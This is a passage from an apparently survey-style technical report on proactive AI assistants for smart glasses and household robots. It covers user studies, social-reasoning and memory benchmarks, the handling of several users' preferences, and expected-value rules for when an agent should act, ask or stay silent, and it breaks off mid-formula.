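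The design has two modules. One chooses what to suggest and whether to present it as a list, a yes-or-no question or an icon. The other chooses whether to use sound, a display or both, and which replies to accept: a word or an "uh-huh", a nod or shake of the head, a hand gesture, or a steady look at a button. In the prototype, GPT-4o receives a single camera image and an estimate of the noise level, describes the situation, and uses six worked examples based on the survey to write a suggestion. In a crowded museum, it might show an icon that opens information about a painting. The prototype turns off voice replies in noisy places, and turns off gaze replies when it asks only by sound, because there is nothing to look at. In the kitchen, it could show the wearer a small teapot icon during a conversation and accept a nod as a yes, but it might then start the kettle when the wearer was only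 nodding to the guest.

Ten people from Google, aged 24 to 36, tried the Sensible Agent prototype and an assistant that waited for a spoken request. They used each one in half of the 12 scenes, some of which were shown as 360-degree video and some physically staged.

| Measure | Voice assistant | Sensible Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (out of 100, lower is better) | 67.2 | 20.3 |
| Overall workload (out of 100, lower is better) | 43.3 | 20.6 |
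| Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| Preference (out of 7, higher is better) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Time per interaction | 16.4 seconds | 28.5 seconds |

Every difference except usability was statistically significant. Sensible Agent was slower because it made a suggestion and then waited for confirmation.

Ten participants are enough to detect a difference as large as the one in effort. Lee and colleagues' test statistic implies that nine of the ten found Sensible Agent less effortful to use. But a study this small could easily miss a real five-point gain in usability, or an uncommon problem. If one user in ten found the suggestions intrusive, a random group of ten would include no such user about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

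The study also has limits that recruiting more colleagues would not fix. All ten participants had used such headsets before, and none had to nod at an assistant that strangers on a real bus could not see. The scenes came from the same six activities as the survey that supplied the model's examples. An experimenter triggered each suggestion, so the study could not test whether the agent would choose a good moment or judge when an interruption was worth the disruption. The other assistant both waited for a request and required speech, so the results don't separate the benefit of unprompted suggestions from that of silent replies.

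### One scene with two meanings

Lee and colleagues entered some facts by hand, such as how familiar the user was with a task and how rushed the user was. A picture of a restaurant doesn't show whether this is someone's first visit. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on the difference between the scene, meaning the people, objects, background and activity that an observer could identify, and the context, which is what the scene means to the person in it. For example, a living room looks the same whether it is "my home" or "someone else's".

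Likewise, if the wearer is in their own kitchen, "Can you get that ready?" gives the robot good reason to open the cupboards and look for tea. If the wearer is visiting and the owner has stepped outside, the words and the camera image could be identical, but the robot has less reason to assume it may go through the owner's things.

The model also includes factors that make an action more or less likely, such as a person's motivation and whether they believe they can do it. Jung and colleagues derive five principles from the model. An agent should match its help to what the person is doing, consider what the situation means to them, choose a suitable time to help, adjust how strongly it intervenes, and let them postpone, change or refuse the help.

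Jung and colleagues have not tested the model, and it does not clearly separate context from what sensors can measure. They count lighting, noise and heart rate as context, although sensors can measure all three. The distinction is most useful for facts that an agent has to remember or ask about, such as whose home it is.

### How well models read social cues

In 2025, models understood little of what people did without words. *MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) contains 806 questions about 101 videos of mime, in which performers act out events without speech or props. People answered 86% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.3% for GPT-4o and 38.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mime is an unusually hard test because the viewer has to imagine the objects. Both models are also now old.

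The best of the newer models scored about as well as people, on average, in a test of more ordinary situations. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.7%, while five people averaged 84.8% on a sample of 300 questions. Video mattered less than one might expect. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 64% from the questions alone and 76.5% with video and a transcript.

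Models were weakest at judging whether and when to respond, wait or stay out of a conversation. The best model answered 66.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for people. A robot could therefore follow a conversation well and still interrupt at the wrong point. Even when models chose the right answer, about half of their explanations had weak support in the video or contradicted it. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,486 human explanations of social interactions, divided into steps that cite what people did, said or sounded like, or knowledge from outside the video. Researchers can compare a model's reasoning with these steps as well as check its answer.

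For AI models, predicting how people would react to a different action is harder than recognising what people intend. In *SocialReasonBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 85.1% on recognising intentions but 50% on questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. People scored roughly 85% to 93% on every type of question.

An agent might also need to judge whether two people know each other before it speaks freely. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of them strangers. With sound and video, the average person was right 60.9% of the time, a majority vote of the raters 71.9% and the best model 66.7%. The gap between the vote and the model could be due to chance. However, the model recognised 91.7% of the pairs who were strangers and only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each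 other. An agent with this bias might be too formal around people the wearer knows, but that is a safer error than being too familiar around strangers.

### Norms that differ between cultures and households

The human baseline in FriendBench comes entirely from raters living in the United States, and Girard and colleagues warn that people elsewhere may read relationships from different cues. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) chose mime for their test in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* partly because people agree more about its meaning than about the meaning of other nonverbal signals.

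The meaning of words also varies between cultures. Under the Iranian custom of taarof, a guest may decline tea once or twice out of politeness before accepting. A robot that takes the first "no" literally could leave such a guest without tea, but repeating the offer to everyone would annoy people who meant their refusal. Guessing a guest's customs from their face or accent would be worse than either, so it is better for the robot to follow the host's lead.

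Some test designers now include these differences in their tests. *RobotValues* (2026), which evaluates household robots when people's values conflict, specifies a country in each scenario. But households in the same country also differ, and neighbours can disagree about whether a robot may speak during dinner. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers planned a robot's reminders separately with each of ten families, including when, where and to whom it would speak. They then ran the robot in each home for four days. Parents liked having the robot take over some of the reminding, but interviews revealed tensions over timing, authority and family dynamics.

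### When people want different things

Suppose the wearer asks for tea and the sister says, "Let's have coffee instead." The assistance games described earlier have one human, whose wishes define the reward. With two people, a designer has to decide how to combine their wishes.

One method is a weighted sum. Suppose tea is worth 10 to the wearer and 0 to the sister, and coffee is worth 6 to the wearer and 8 to the sister. If the wearer's wishes have weight *w* and the sister's have weight 1 − *w*, the robot should make tea when

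10*w* > 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is more than two-thirds. With equal weights, it should make coffee. The arithmetic is easy, but no sensor can put two people's preferences on a common scale, and either person could exaggerate once they knew how the robot decided.

Current software for agents with several users often avoids the comparison by ranking people. The instructions in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tell the model to satisfy everyone if it can, and otherwise to obey the user with more authority. *Harness-MU* (2026) uses a similar rule. In its example, one user wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a lower-ranked user wants "Best regards". The letter ends "Yours sincerely", but it also includes the bullet points a third user requested, because they conflict with neither preference. In the kitchen, the robot could likewise make both a pot of tea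 and a cup of coffee. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that also considers people's arguments for their preferences, so the decision can depend on good reasons as well as rank.

Ranking people by authority works in an office where everyone knows who is in charge, but members of a family may disagree about who that is. Authority also depends on the subject. The wearer can reasonably decide which cupboards the robot opens, but has no special claim to decide what her sister drinks. A robot could follow each person's wishes on matters that are theirs to decide, provided it knows who lives there and who is responsible for any children. If the sisters disagree about something they share, such as whether to have tea now or after a walk, the robot can wait for them to settle it.

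## What the agent remembers about its user

The same words and glance can mean different things from different people. If someone who makes a pot of tea every afternoon looks at the teapot and says "Can you get that ready?", they probably mean tea. A coffee drinker who keeps the filters behind the teapot may well mean coffee. Based on its records of the user, a robot might start with priors of 0.7 for coffee, 0.1 for tea and 0.2 for clearing the counter. With the likelihoods used earlier, the same sensor evidence would then give probabilities of 0.65 for coffee and 0.28 for tea.

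Memory also supplies details the person leaves out, such as which tea their sister drinks. And it can give an agent a reason to speak unprompted.

### Four kinds of memory

| Kind | What it holds | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Recent context | Words, images and actions from the last few seconds or minutes | The wearer has just filled the kettle |
| Records of events (episodic memory) | What happened at a particular time and place | On Sunday the sister left her tea because it had milk in it |
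| General facts and preferences (semantic memory) | What holds across many occasions | The sister takes her tea black |
| Prospective memory | Something to do later, and the occasion for doing it | Buy more tea when next passing the shop |

*MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant developed at Meta that stores both general facts about its user and records of events, which serve different purposes. In one example, the general fact is that the user is sensitive to caffeine, and the event is that caffeine pills kept them wired for hours a week ago. When the user comes across the pills again, the assistant can use the fact to justify a warning and the event to remind them how they felt last time.

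Remembering to act on a fact (prospective memory) is harder for language models than recalling it, because no question prompts the action. *TriggerBench* tested both abilities on the same material. Models recalled facts almost perfectly from up to 100,000 tokens of text, but they got much worse at remembering to act on them as the text grew longer. More reasoning helped, though it could also make a model issue reminders all the time.

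### Deciding what to keep

An agent that watches through a camera builds its memories in a cycle. It cuts the continuous stream into events, decides which to store, summarises them and indexes the summaries. Later it retrieves the memories relevant to the current situation, updates them when things change, and forgets or sets aside those that no longer apply.

Dividing the wearer's day into events is difficult because everyday events have no clear boundaries. If the wearer fills the kettle, answers the door and comes back to make the tea, an agent that starts a new event at every change of scene will store the tea-making as separate events.

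*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose what to keep and when to start and stop recording or tracking it. Thirteen models watched egocentric video at one frame per second, with no instructions from the wearer. The benchmark has 300 clips of everyday life, averaging about three minutes, and a separate set of 100 clips from laboratories. At the easier level, a model sends one message when something worth remembering happens. At the harder level, it has to start a recording or tracking tool, keep it running and stop it at the right time.

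The table gives the best everyday results for each family of tasks. F1 is high only when a model catches most occasions and raises few false alarms. The last column shows how well a model answered multiple-choice questions from the frames it had kept.

| Task family | What the agent should keep | Best F1 for messages | Best accuracy from its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information capture | Text that will soon be out of view, such as a nutrition label | 13.8% | 66.5% |
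| State tracking | Whether something is on or open, such as a running tap | 19.0% | 34.2% |
| Location tracking | Where the wearer picked up an object and put it down | 18.7% | 36.1% |

False alarms account for much of this. The model that caught the most occasions for information capture (79.5%) was right in only about one message in 50. Another model opened 111 one-second tracks in a clip with seven events, and a third never closed its tracks. The models were much better at describing events than at noticing them. When they caught an event at the harder level, their closing message named the right object and outcome 87.8% of the time on average.

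For information capture, the frames that models kept led to better answers than evenly spaced frames, but for the other two families this was true about half the time. When Liao and colleagues supplied the correct stretches of video, accuracy was at least 20 points higher in 34 of 36 comparisons, so better selection would help a great deal. The proprietary models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, and larger ones may select better.

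Liao and colleagues conclude that models time their actions correctly only when the allowed margin of error is wide. Among messages that matched a real event, most models sent 50% to 80% within a second of the correct moment, but only 10% to 30% within 0.2 seconds. For starting a tool, the figures were 30% to 60% within a second and 5% to 20% within 0.2 seconds.

Results under the strict limit partly reflect the test's frame rate. At one frame per second, a model that reacted instantly to the first frame of an event could still be almost a second late. If events begin at random points between frames, only about a fifth of its reactions would fall within 0.2 seconds. This could explain why messages were typically about 0.4 seconds late, but not why models typically took between 1.0 and 3.5 seconds too long to start a tool. A half-second delay does little harm if a label stays in view, but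 three seconds may be too long for a sign the wearer walks past.

### What is lost when video and sound become text

Many agents store text descriptions because they are easy to search and a language model can read them later. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent from Columbia University. A vision-language model summarises each short clip in two or three sentences, a speech recogniser produces a transcript with speakers labelled, and the agent stores phone notifications as text.

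If the description says "the user picks up a blue tin", the agent can't later work out which of two blue tins it was. The transcript also leaves out tone and pauses. Xu and colleagues tell the vision-language model to describe only what it can see and not to infer feelings, intentions or identities. This keeps some bad guesses out of memory, but a later model then has less evidence for making better ones.

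Xu and colleagues tested their agent on pre-written descriptions and then on video and audio. It found the relevant past event about equally often, 81% and 83% of the time, but its F1 for giving the right reminder fell from 75.2% to 65.5%. They attribute the fall to missing detail, which made it harder for the agent to recognise what the person needed to do. The second test used only half as many cases, so the comparison is rough. The score fell by 20.0 points without the video and by 4.9 without the audio. Software generated much of the speech from written text, so the test is a poor measure of how much tone helps.

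### Remembering to return a library book

ProMemAgent is meant to help with intentions that people never state and can act on only later. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, someone runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery shop, where they could buy more.

1. On Monday evening, the wearer finishes a library book with a slip that says "due Friday". The agent stores a description of the scene and extracts up to three facts, such as "the user has finished a library book due on Friday".
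2. It indexes each fact by when it might matter. One cue is a situation, "the user is walking near the library", and another is a time, "before Friday evening".
3. It compares each new event with earlier facts. If the wearer's sister says on Wednesday that she has returned the book, the agent links her remark to Monday's fact.
4. On Thursday, the wearer passes the library. The agent retrieves two past events that resemble the present scene and eight whose cues fit the situation or the time, along with any later developments linked to them.
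5. A language model reads these events and decides whether there was something to do, whether it still needs doing and whether the wearer can do it now. It speaks only if all three are true.

The cues matter because the moment when a user needs a reminder may look nothing like the original event. A street outside a library, for example, doesn't resemble someone reading on a sofa. ProMemAgent found the original event for 81% of delayed intentions with cue-based retrieval, but only 26% without it. The version without cues still found the right event for 99.5% of direct questions about the past. An agent can therefore reliably answer "When is my book due?" and still fail to remind its user to return the book when they pass the library.

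### How ProMemAgent performed on CPMBench

To test the agent, Xu and colleagues built CPMBench, which has 250 scenarios in four versions each. In the library scenario, the wearer might pass the library with the book still to return, be somewhere they cannot return it, pass the library after the sister has returned it, or never have had a book to return. Only the first calls for a reminder. Each of the 1,000 timelines contains 200 events, with an average of 114.5 between the start of the intention and the decision about whether to remind the wearer. People wrote 100 of the scenarios, and language models generated the other 150, which people then checked.

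The table compares ProMemAgent with some of the 19 baselines. A-Mem and T-Mem are general memory systems for language models. The version of T-Mem shown searches for memories by how they might be useful later.

| System | Found the original event | Intentions it acted on correctly | Needless reminders when it should stay silent | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMemAgent | 81.3% | 66.7% | 4.3% | 75.2% |
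| GPT-5.4, reading the whole history | – | 77.2% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the whole history | – | 48.8% | 5.3% | 60.3% |
| A-Mem with GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 31.7% | 7.3% | 42.4% |
| T-Mem with GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 36.6% | 15.0% | 42.3% |
| Similarity search with GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 19.5% | 6.3% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.4 caught more intentions than ProMemAgent, but in the 300 cases where no reminder was needed, it gave 72 reminders, while ProMemAgent gave 13. Without the links between events, ProMemAgent's rate of needless reminders rose from 4.3% to 14.7%, because it missed news such as the sister's trip to the library.

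Training also gave ProMemAgent an advantage. Xu and colleagues trained its small reasoning model on other CPMBench scenarios, whereas GPT-5.4 had no such training. On three categories left out of the training, ProMemAgent still scored 74.0%, against 66.9% for GPT-5.4 with the full history. With the same retrieved memories but an untrained reasoning model, it scored 52.6%. The new index clearly finds more of the right events, but ProMemAgent needs a trained reasoning model to beat a strong model that reads the full history.

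A quarter of the test cases in CPMBench called for a reminder, but far fewer moments in real life would. If an agent made 100 decisions a day and only one called for a reminder, the same rates would give about four needless reminders a day and two useful ones every three days. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because many of the cases where the agent should stay silent were designed to prompt a needless reminder.

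The benchmark also supplies already segmented events and a description of each user's habits, so it skips the step that gave models so much trouble in Liao and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test continuous recording and that the benchmark covers only English and eight everyday categories. They leave open how to store or govern such records, which may include bystanders and may face legal restrictions.

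### Searching a year of records

Zeng and colleagues gave models a much longer history to search. Each simulated user had about a year of records, averaging 618,000 tokens, of which only 0.19% was relevant to the reminder. A model succeeded if it spoke exactly once, at the right time and with the right content. They tested GPT-5.3-Chat on 150 clips.

| | Memories supplied only at the right time | Model had to choose the time |
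|---|---|---|
| Correct memory supplied | 96% | 38% |
| Memory found by ordinary search | 15.3% | 8% |

The 96% is an upper limit, because the memory's arrival also signalled when to speak. Still, the results show that finding the memory and choosing the time are separate problems. Summarising the year in 200 to 300 words didn't solve either problem, and no model given such a summary scored above 4.4%.

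Zeng and colleagues' own agent indexes memories by object and marks those with unfinished business. A separate model call then checks whether a retrieved memory is worth an interruption. This design raised GPT-5.3-Chat's score to 38%, and a smaller model with extra training reached 42.4%. When the researchers removed the relevant memory, the smaller model spoke needlessly in 15.3% of clips with the new design, compared with 77.3% with ordinary search. The agent also needs to remember its earlier remarks. When the researchers hid them, its score fell from 37.3% to 8.0%.

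### What the wearer has in mind now

A person's working memory holds only a few things at once during a task, and a badly timed reminder can push one of them out. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that estimate what is in the wearer's working memory. The model holds up to seven items, each an object the camera detects or speech the microphone picks up, and groups them into at most four episodes.

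Each item has a recency of 1 − t/30, where t is the number of seconds since the glasses last picked it up. It also has a relevance to the current task and an importance, both from 0 to 1. When the store is full, a new item replaces the one with the lowest value of

0.3 × recency + 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × importance

Suppose the wearer heard "Dad wants two sugars" 15 seconds ago. With a relevance of 0.8 and an importance of 0.6, the remark scores 0.65. A cereal box that the camera recorded 24 seconds ago, with a relevance and importance of 0.1 each, scores 0.13, so the model treats the box as something the wearer has forgotten.

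The system treats its own message as one more item. It adds 0.6 times the message's importance to 0.4 times its relevance, then subtracts the value of whatever the message would displace and a penalty for interfering with other things the wearer has heard. It speaks at once if the result is above 0.75, holds the message for later if the result is between 0 and 0.75, and otherwise discards it. The sum of weighted importance and relevance cannot exceed 1, so the system never speaks at once if the two deductions total 0.25 or more.

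Twelve research engineers and scientists did tasks such as laying a table while an experimenter talked to them. They used ProMemAssist for half the tasks and, for the rest, a system that used a language model to time its messages. Participants responded positively to 32 of the 130 messages that ProMemAssist delivered immediately, and to 31 of the other system's 332. They also reported less frustration with ProMemAssist (2.32 out of 7, compared with 3.14), but their ratings of timing and interruption did not differ significantly.

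The study doesn't establish that the glasses inferred what people had in mind. A camera can detect a spoon the wearer never noticed, and the system sometimes stored things the experimenter had done. A simpler filter based only on importance and relevance might have worked just as well, but Pu and colleagues did not test one.

### One-off choices and lapsed preferences

If the user buys Darjeeling for a guest, an agent may record that the user likes Darjeeling and serve it to them for months. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent such errors by recording the evidence for each claim, where it applies and whether it still holds.

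| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks strong black tea | Made it on 30 mornings | Breakfast | Active |
| Wants Darjeeling | Bought it once | The guest's visit | Active |
| Takes sugar | Said so in March | All tea | Superseded in June by "no sugar for me now" |
| Is trying to lose weight | Said so in May | Food and drink | Retracted: asked the robot to stop mentioning it |

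A retracted claim may still be true, but the agent should no longer use it. A system that deletes old entries loses the distinction between retracted and false claims, and one that keeps every entry without recording its status has to guess which is current.

Lu and colleagues tested the records on PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 questions that includes changed preferences and requests to forget. An agent using them chose the right answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the best rival memory system and 56.9% when the agent read the full history. Most of the benefit came from training a model to write the records for the current request. Without the request, accuracy fell to about 40%.

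The labels themselves helped less. A version trained to write plain bullet points was 1.3 points less accurate with one agent and 1.9 points less accurate with another. When agents had to place orders and make bookings, the plain version was more consistent. With one agent, it completed 17.3% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 13.1% for the labelled version. A label such as "this visit only" helps a person check the memory, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will act on it.

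An agent can also retrieve all the right memories and misuse them, an error that better search would not correct. In a case from *EvoMemState* (2026), a user once enjoyed hiking, later came to prefer beaches and is now recovering from a knee injury. If the agent retrieves only the first memory, it will suggest a hiking trip. Even with all three memories, it may do the same if it gives the old hobby too much weight. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. In one of its cases, an agent acknowledged that one model had better figures for summarising financial reports but recommended another because the user generally preferred it.

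### When a guess becomes evidence

A stored guess is more dangerous than one that isn't stored because the agent may later retrieve it as a fact. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a system extracts from a user's messages and conclusions it draws from those facts. For example, "the user bought decaffeinated tea" is an extracted fact and "the user has a heart condition" would be a conclusion, but they look alike once the agent stores both as sentences in the same memory.

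*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had saved and rated how well the user's words supported each one, from "directly stated" to "unsupported or contradicted". One memory described a user as relying heavily on ChatGPT because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A reader cannot tell from the memory alone whether the user gave those reasons or the model supplied them.

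The teapot example shows how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose the robot bases its priors on ten confirmed requests: five for tea, three for coffee and two to clear the counter. The wearer then makes the ambiguous request on ten more days. Each time, the robot gives tea a probability of 0.80, gets no confirmation and records "wanted tea". Tea now accounts for 15 of its 20 records, so the prior rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The robot would then give tea a posterior probability of 0.92 for the same words and glance.

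Ten glances at a teapot are some evidence of a habit, so the prior should rise a little. If the robot had recorded each guess as 0.80 for tea, 0.16 for coffee and 0.04 for clearing the counter, the prior would have reached 0.65 and the posterior 0.88. Storing only "wanted tea" loses the uncertainty in each guess. Treating the user's silence as confirmation would make that error worse, as it would have with Satori.

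Emotion estimates carry the same risk, because a model given only the summary "mostly stressful week" has no information about how unreliable the underlying pulse readings were.

As a partial safeguard, ProMemAgent uses its guesses about future relevance only to find past events, then gives the reasoning model the original descriptions of those events as evidence. Lu and colleagues' records similarly cite the observations behind each claim. However, the researchers did not check the facts in the records they used for training, so a citation could point to an observation that doesn't support the claim.

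### Letting people inspect and correct memories

Users can correct a wrong conclusion more easily if they can see where it came from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* showed participants what a system had inferred about them and which of their messages had led to it. A kitchen robot might similarly show "prefers Darjeeling" beside the single purchase that prompted it, and the user could change the entry to apply to guests instead.

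People who tried ProMemAssist wanted this kind of influence. Five of the 12 felt they had little control over the system, often because they could not give it feedback, while another five felt in control because they could ignore it. One participant wanted it to learn that they always forget their keys. The prototype could not accept corrections, so Pu and colleagues could not measure whether they would improve its reminders. Lu and colleagues measured how well models used the evidence and status labels, but not whether those labels help people find mistakes.

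Deleting a memory may not be enough to make an agent forget. Lu and colleagues' system keeps the full log of interactions and writes new records from it whenever the user makes a different request. If a user deleted the record "prefers Darjeeling" but the purchase behind it stayed in the log, the system could infer the preference again. To prevent this, the designer has to delete the log entry too, or record that the user rejected the conclusion.

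## When to act, ask or stay silent

The robot in the kitchen has combined the wearer's words, their glance and its prior into a probability of 0.80 that they want tea. It could make the tea, ask, or wait for more evidence. The best choice depends on that probability and on how much the wearer would mind a mistake, a question or a missed chance to help.

Designers usually start from a rule that Eric Horvitz proposed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), that software should step in when the expected benefit to the user outweighs the expected harm. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype. Each time someone opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if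 it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check if it was high.

LookOut never became a product, but everyday software now makes similar choices. Bilge Mutlu's lecture *AI as Design Material* gives the example of Google Maps, which may reroute a driver around a closed road, ask whether they want a route that saves five minutes, or only show the traffic.

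### When acting beats silence

Suppose a right action is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs C, and silence is worth 0. If p is the probability that the action is right, acting has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

As in the off-switch example, suppose the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one −20. Acting is then better than doing nothing if the probability of being right is above 20/30, or 0.667. At a probability of 0.80, making the tea has an expected value of 4, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

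B and C measure how much better or worse acting is than silence, so they change with the situation. Horvitz gives the example of a user in a rush, for whom a missed chance to help is worse. If a guest is already at the door and B rises to 40, the threshold drops to 0.333. Someone concentrating on another task loses more from an unwanted action. If C rises to 60, the threshold becomes 0.857, and at a probability of 0.80 the robot should leave the teapot alone.

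LookOut let users enter their own values or set the thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier than putting a number on annoyance, but it still implies a trade-off between wrong actions and right ones. A user who wants the robot to act only above a probability of 0.9 is treating a wrong action as nine times as bad as a right one is good.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Now suppose a question costs the wearer 1 and always settles the matter. The wearer says what they want, the robot does it, and the result is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting immediately is worth only 4, so the robot should ask. Acting overtakes asking only when

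10p − 20(1 − p) > 9

which requires a probability above 0.967. If the wearer can easily undo a wrong action, so that it costs 2 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 0.917. A cheap question is hard to beat, even when mistakes are cheap too.

Real questions don't always settle the matter, because the wearer may be undecided or want nothing. Wanting nothing matters most for a proactive agent, which has no request to go on. If the robot offers tea to someone who wants nothing, it loses 1 and gains nothing, so asking is worth 10p − 1. With the original penalties, silence is then best below a probability of 0.10, asking from 0.10 to 0.95, and acting above 0.95. These are the two thresholds in Horvitz's analysis.

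An agent also needs a rule for what to do when the user doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. According to Mutlu, the Apple Watch asks wearers whether they are OK after a suspected fall and calls the emergency services if they don't reply within 60 seconds. Someone who has fallen may be unable to reply, and a needless call is much less serious than a death. For something minor, such as a pot of tea, the agent should treat silence as a no.

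### When the wearer is in conversation

A question is more disruptive if the wearer is talking to someone. Suppose we subtract 7 for the disruption, which leaves asking worth 3. Acting is still worth 4, so a robot following the rule makes the tea without checking.

A designer may not want the robot to act without asking here, because the calculation raised the penalty for asking but left the penalty for a mistake unchanged. Someone deep in conversation is also less likely to notice that the robot has picked up the wrong tin and stop it in time. If that raises the penalty for a wrong action above 25, asking is better again. A robot that follows the rule strictly will act on its own most often when people are least able to object. The choice also depends on an accurate probability. With the penalties used in the calculation, acting is better than asking only if the probability that the robot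 is right is above 0.767, so a robot that estimates 0.80 when it should estimate 0.75 will act when it should ask.

The robot has better options than asking now or going ahead. It could wait for a pause to ask. If the delay lowers the value by 2 and the question then lowers it by only 1, asking later is worth 7. It could also do a smaller part of the job, such as boiling some water, which would suit tea or filter coffee. The probability that the user wants one of those is 0.96. Horvitz recommended that software do less but do it correctly when it is uncertain, and LookOut showed the whole week when it could not work out which day an email referred to.

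A third option is to make the question less intrusive, as Sensible Agent did with its small icons. *Jarvis* (2026) tested an agent that joins group conversations, either by speaking at once or by raising a hand and waiting for permission. People rated it 3.57 when it spoke at once and 4.70 when it raised a hand, with higher scores meaning less intrusive. But everyone tried the hand-raising version second, so they may have rated it higher because they had got used to the agent.

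### The missing price of an interruption

The penalties in these examples are invented, and researchers have no agreed way to measure real ones. Tao An's 2026 survey, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, describes two bodies of research that barely cite each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers carefully modelled the drawbacks of interrupting people, but their agents could do little after interrupting. For instance, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey showed in 2004 that the effect of an interruption depends on when it falls within a task. In 2008, Gloria Mark and colleagues found that people made up for interruptions by working faster, but felt more stress. Since 2024, researchers have built capable agents but have modelled the drawbacks of interrupting only piecemeal. One system penalises false alarms, while another counts mental effort, breaches of social norms or computing time.

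*PRISM*, by Fu, Tan and colleagues, describes an agent that follows a rule close to Horvitz's. The agent estimates the probability that the user will accept help, and steps in only if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is calculated from the penalties for a false alarm and for missed help, which the designer still has to set.

The lack of a measure of how much an interruption bothers someone also makes it hard to train agents by trial and error, because training needs a score for each decision. An points out that mobile health apps have such a score. An app can decide at random whether to send a prompt, then measure a validated outcome, such as how much the person walks soon afterwards. A household agent has no equivalent, since a person may drink the tea it offers but resent the interruption, or refuse the tea but be glad of the offer. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit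 penalty for interrupting and has checked that its scoring can distinguish between policies. Studies with users would be needed to find out whether the penalties match how people feel.

### How tests count mistakes

Researchers haven't agreed on how much each kind of mistake should count, so each test of proactive timing counts mistakes in its own way. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) present an agent with separate moments and check whether it speaks. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people judged what agents did with someone's apps. Other tests use continuous video of people doing practical tasks, including the EgoProactive contest, which *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes from a winning team's point of view, and two cooking benchmarks examined in *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026).

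| Test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| ContextAgentBench | Share of all samples | Share of all samples |
| ProVoice-Bench (Xu, Wang and Wang) | Share of the samples that called for silence | Share of the samples that called for a response |
| HALO | Help that people reject as premature or excessive | Silence that people reject, or help they find late or insufficient |
| EgoProactive | Each one lowers the scores for both interrupting and staying silent | The same; a cue in the wrong 8-second segment can count as a miss and a false alarm |
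| Cooking benchmarks | One false alarm cancels all credit for completing that step | A confirmation more than 15 seconds early or late earns nothing |

An agent can look much better when its false alarms are counted as a share of all samples rather than only those where it should stay silent. ContextAgentBench has 1,000 samples, each a written description of what someone sees and hears, along with any phone notifications. People wrote 200 of them, and language models generated the rest, which people then checked. Each sample has a score from 1 to 5 for how much it calls for help, and the agent should act at 3 or above. The best small model that Yang and colleagues trained made the right decision in 89.4% of all samples, missed a need for help in 1.3% and raised a false alarm in 9.1%.

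That 9.1% understates how often the best model spoke when it should have stayed silent, because it is a share of all samples, including those that called for help, where a false alarm was impossible. Another method in the same comparison raised false alarms in 30.6% of samples, so at least that many called for silence. A third missed needed help in 41.1%, so at most 58.9% called for silence. The best model therefore spoke needlessly in roughly 15% to 30% of the samples that called for silence.

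### Agents that speak too readily

ProVoice-Bench measures that rate directly. Its 1,182 samples of synthetic speech cover four tasks: noticing an unstated wish, waiting for a topic the user has named, listening for a sound such as an alarm, and correcting someone whose words contradict their phone's records. About half the samples call for a response. The model Step-Audio-R1 responded to 94.1% of those, but also to 86.6% of the others. When it reasoned before answering, it still responded to 87.6% of the samples that called for a response, but to only 29.1% of the others.

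Adding costs can change which model looks best. If a share s of moments calls for help, and an agent catches a share r of them and responds needlessly to a share f of the rest, its average value per moment is

s × r × B − (1 − s) × f × C

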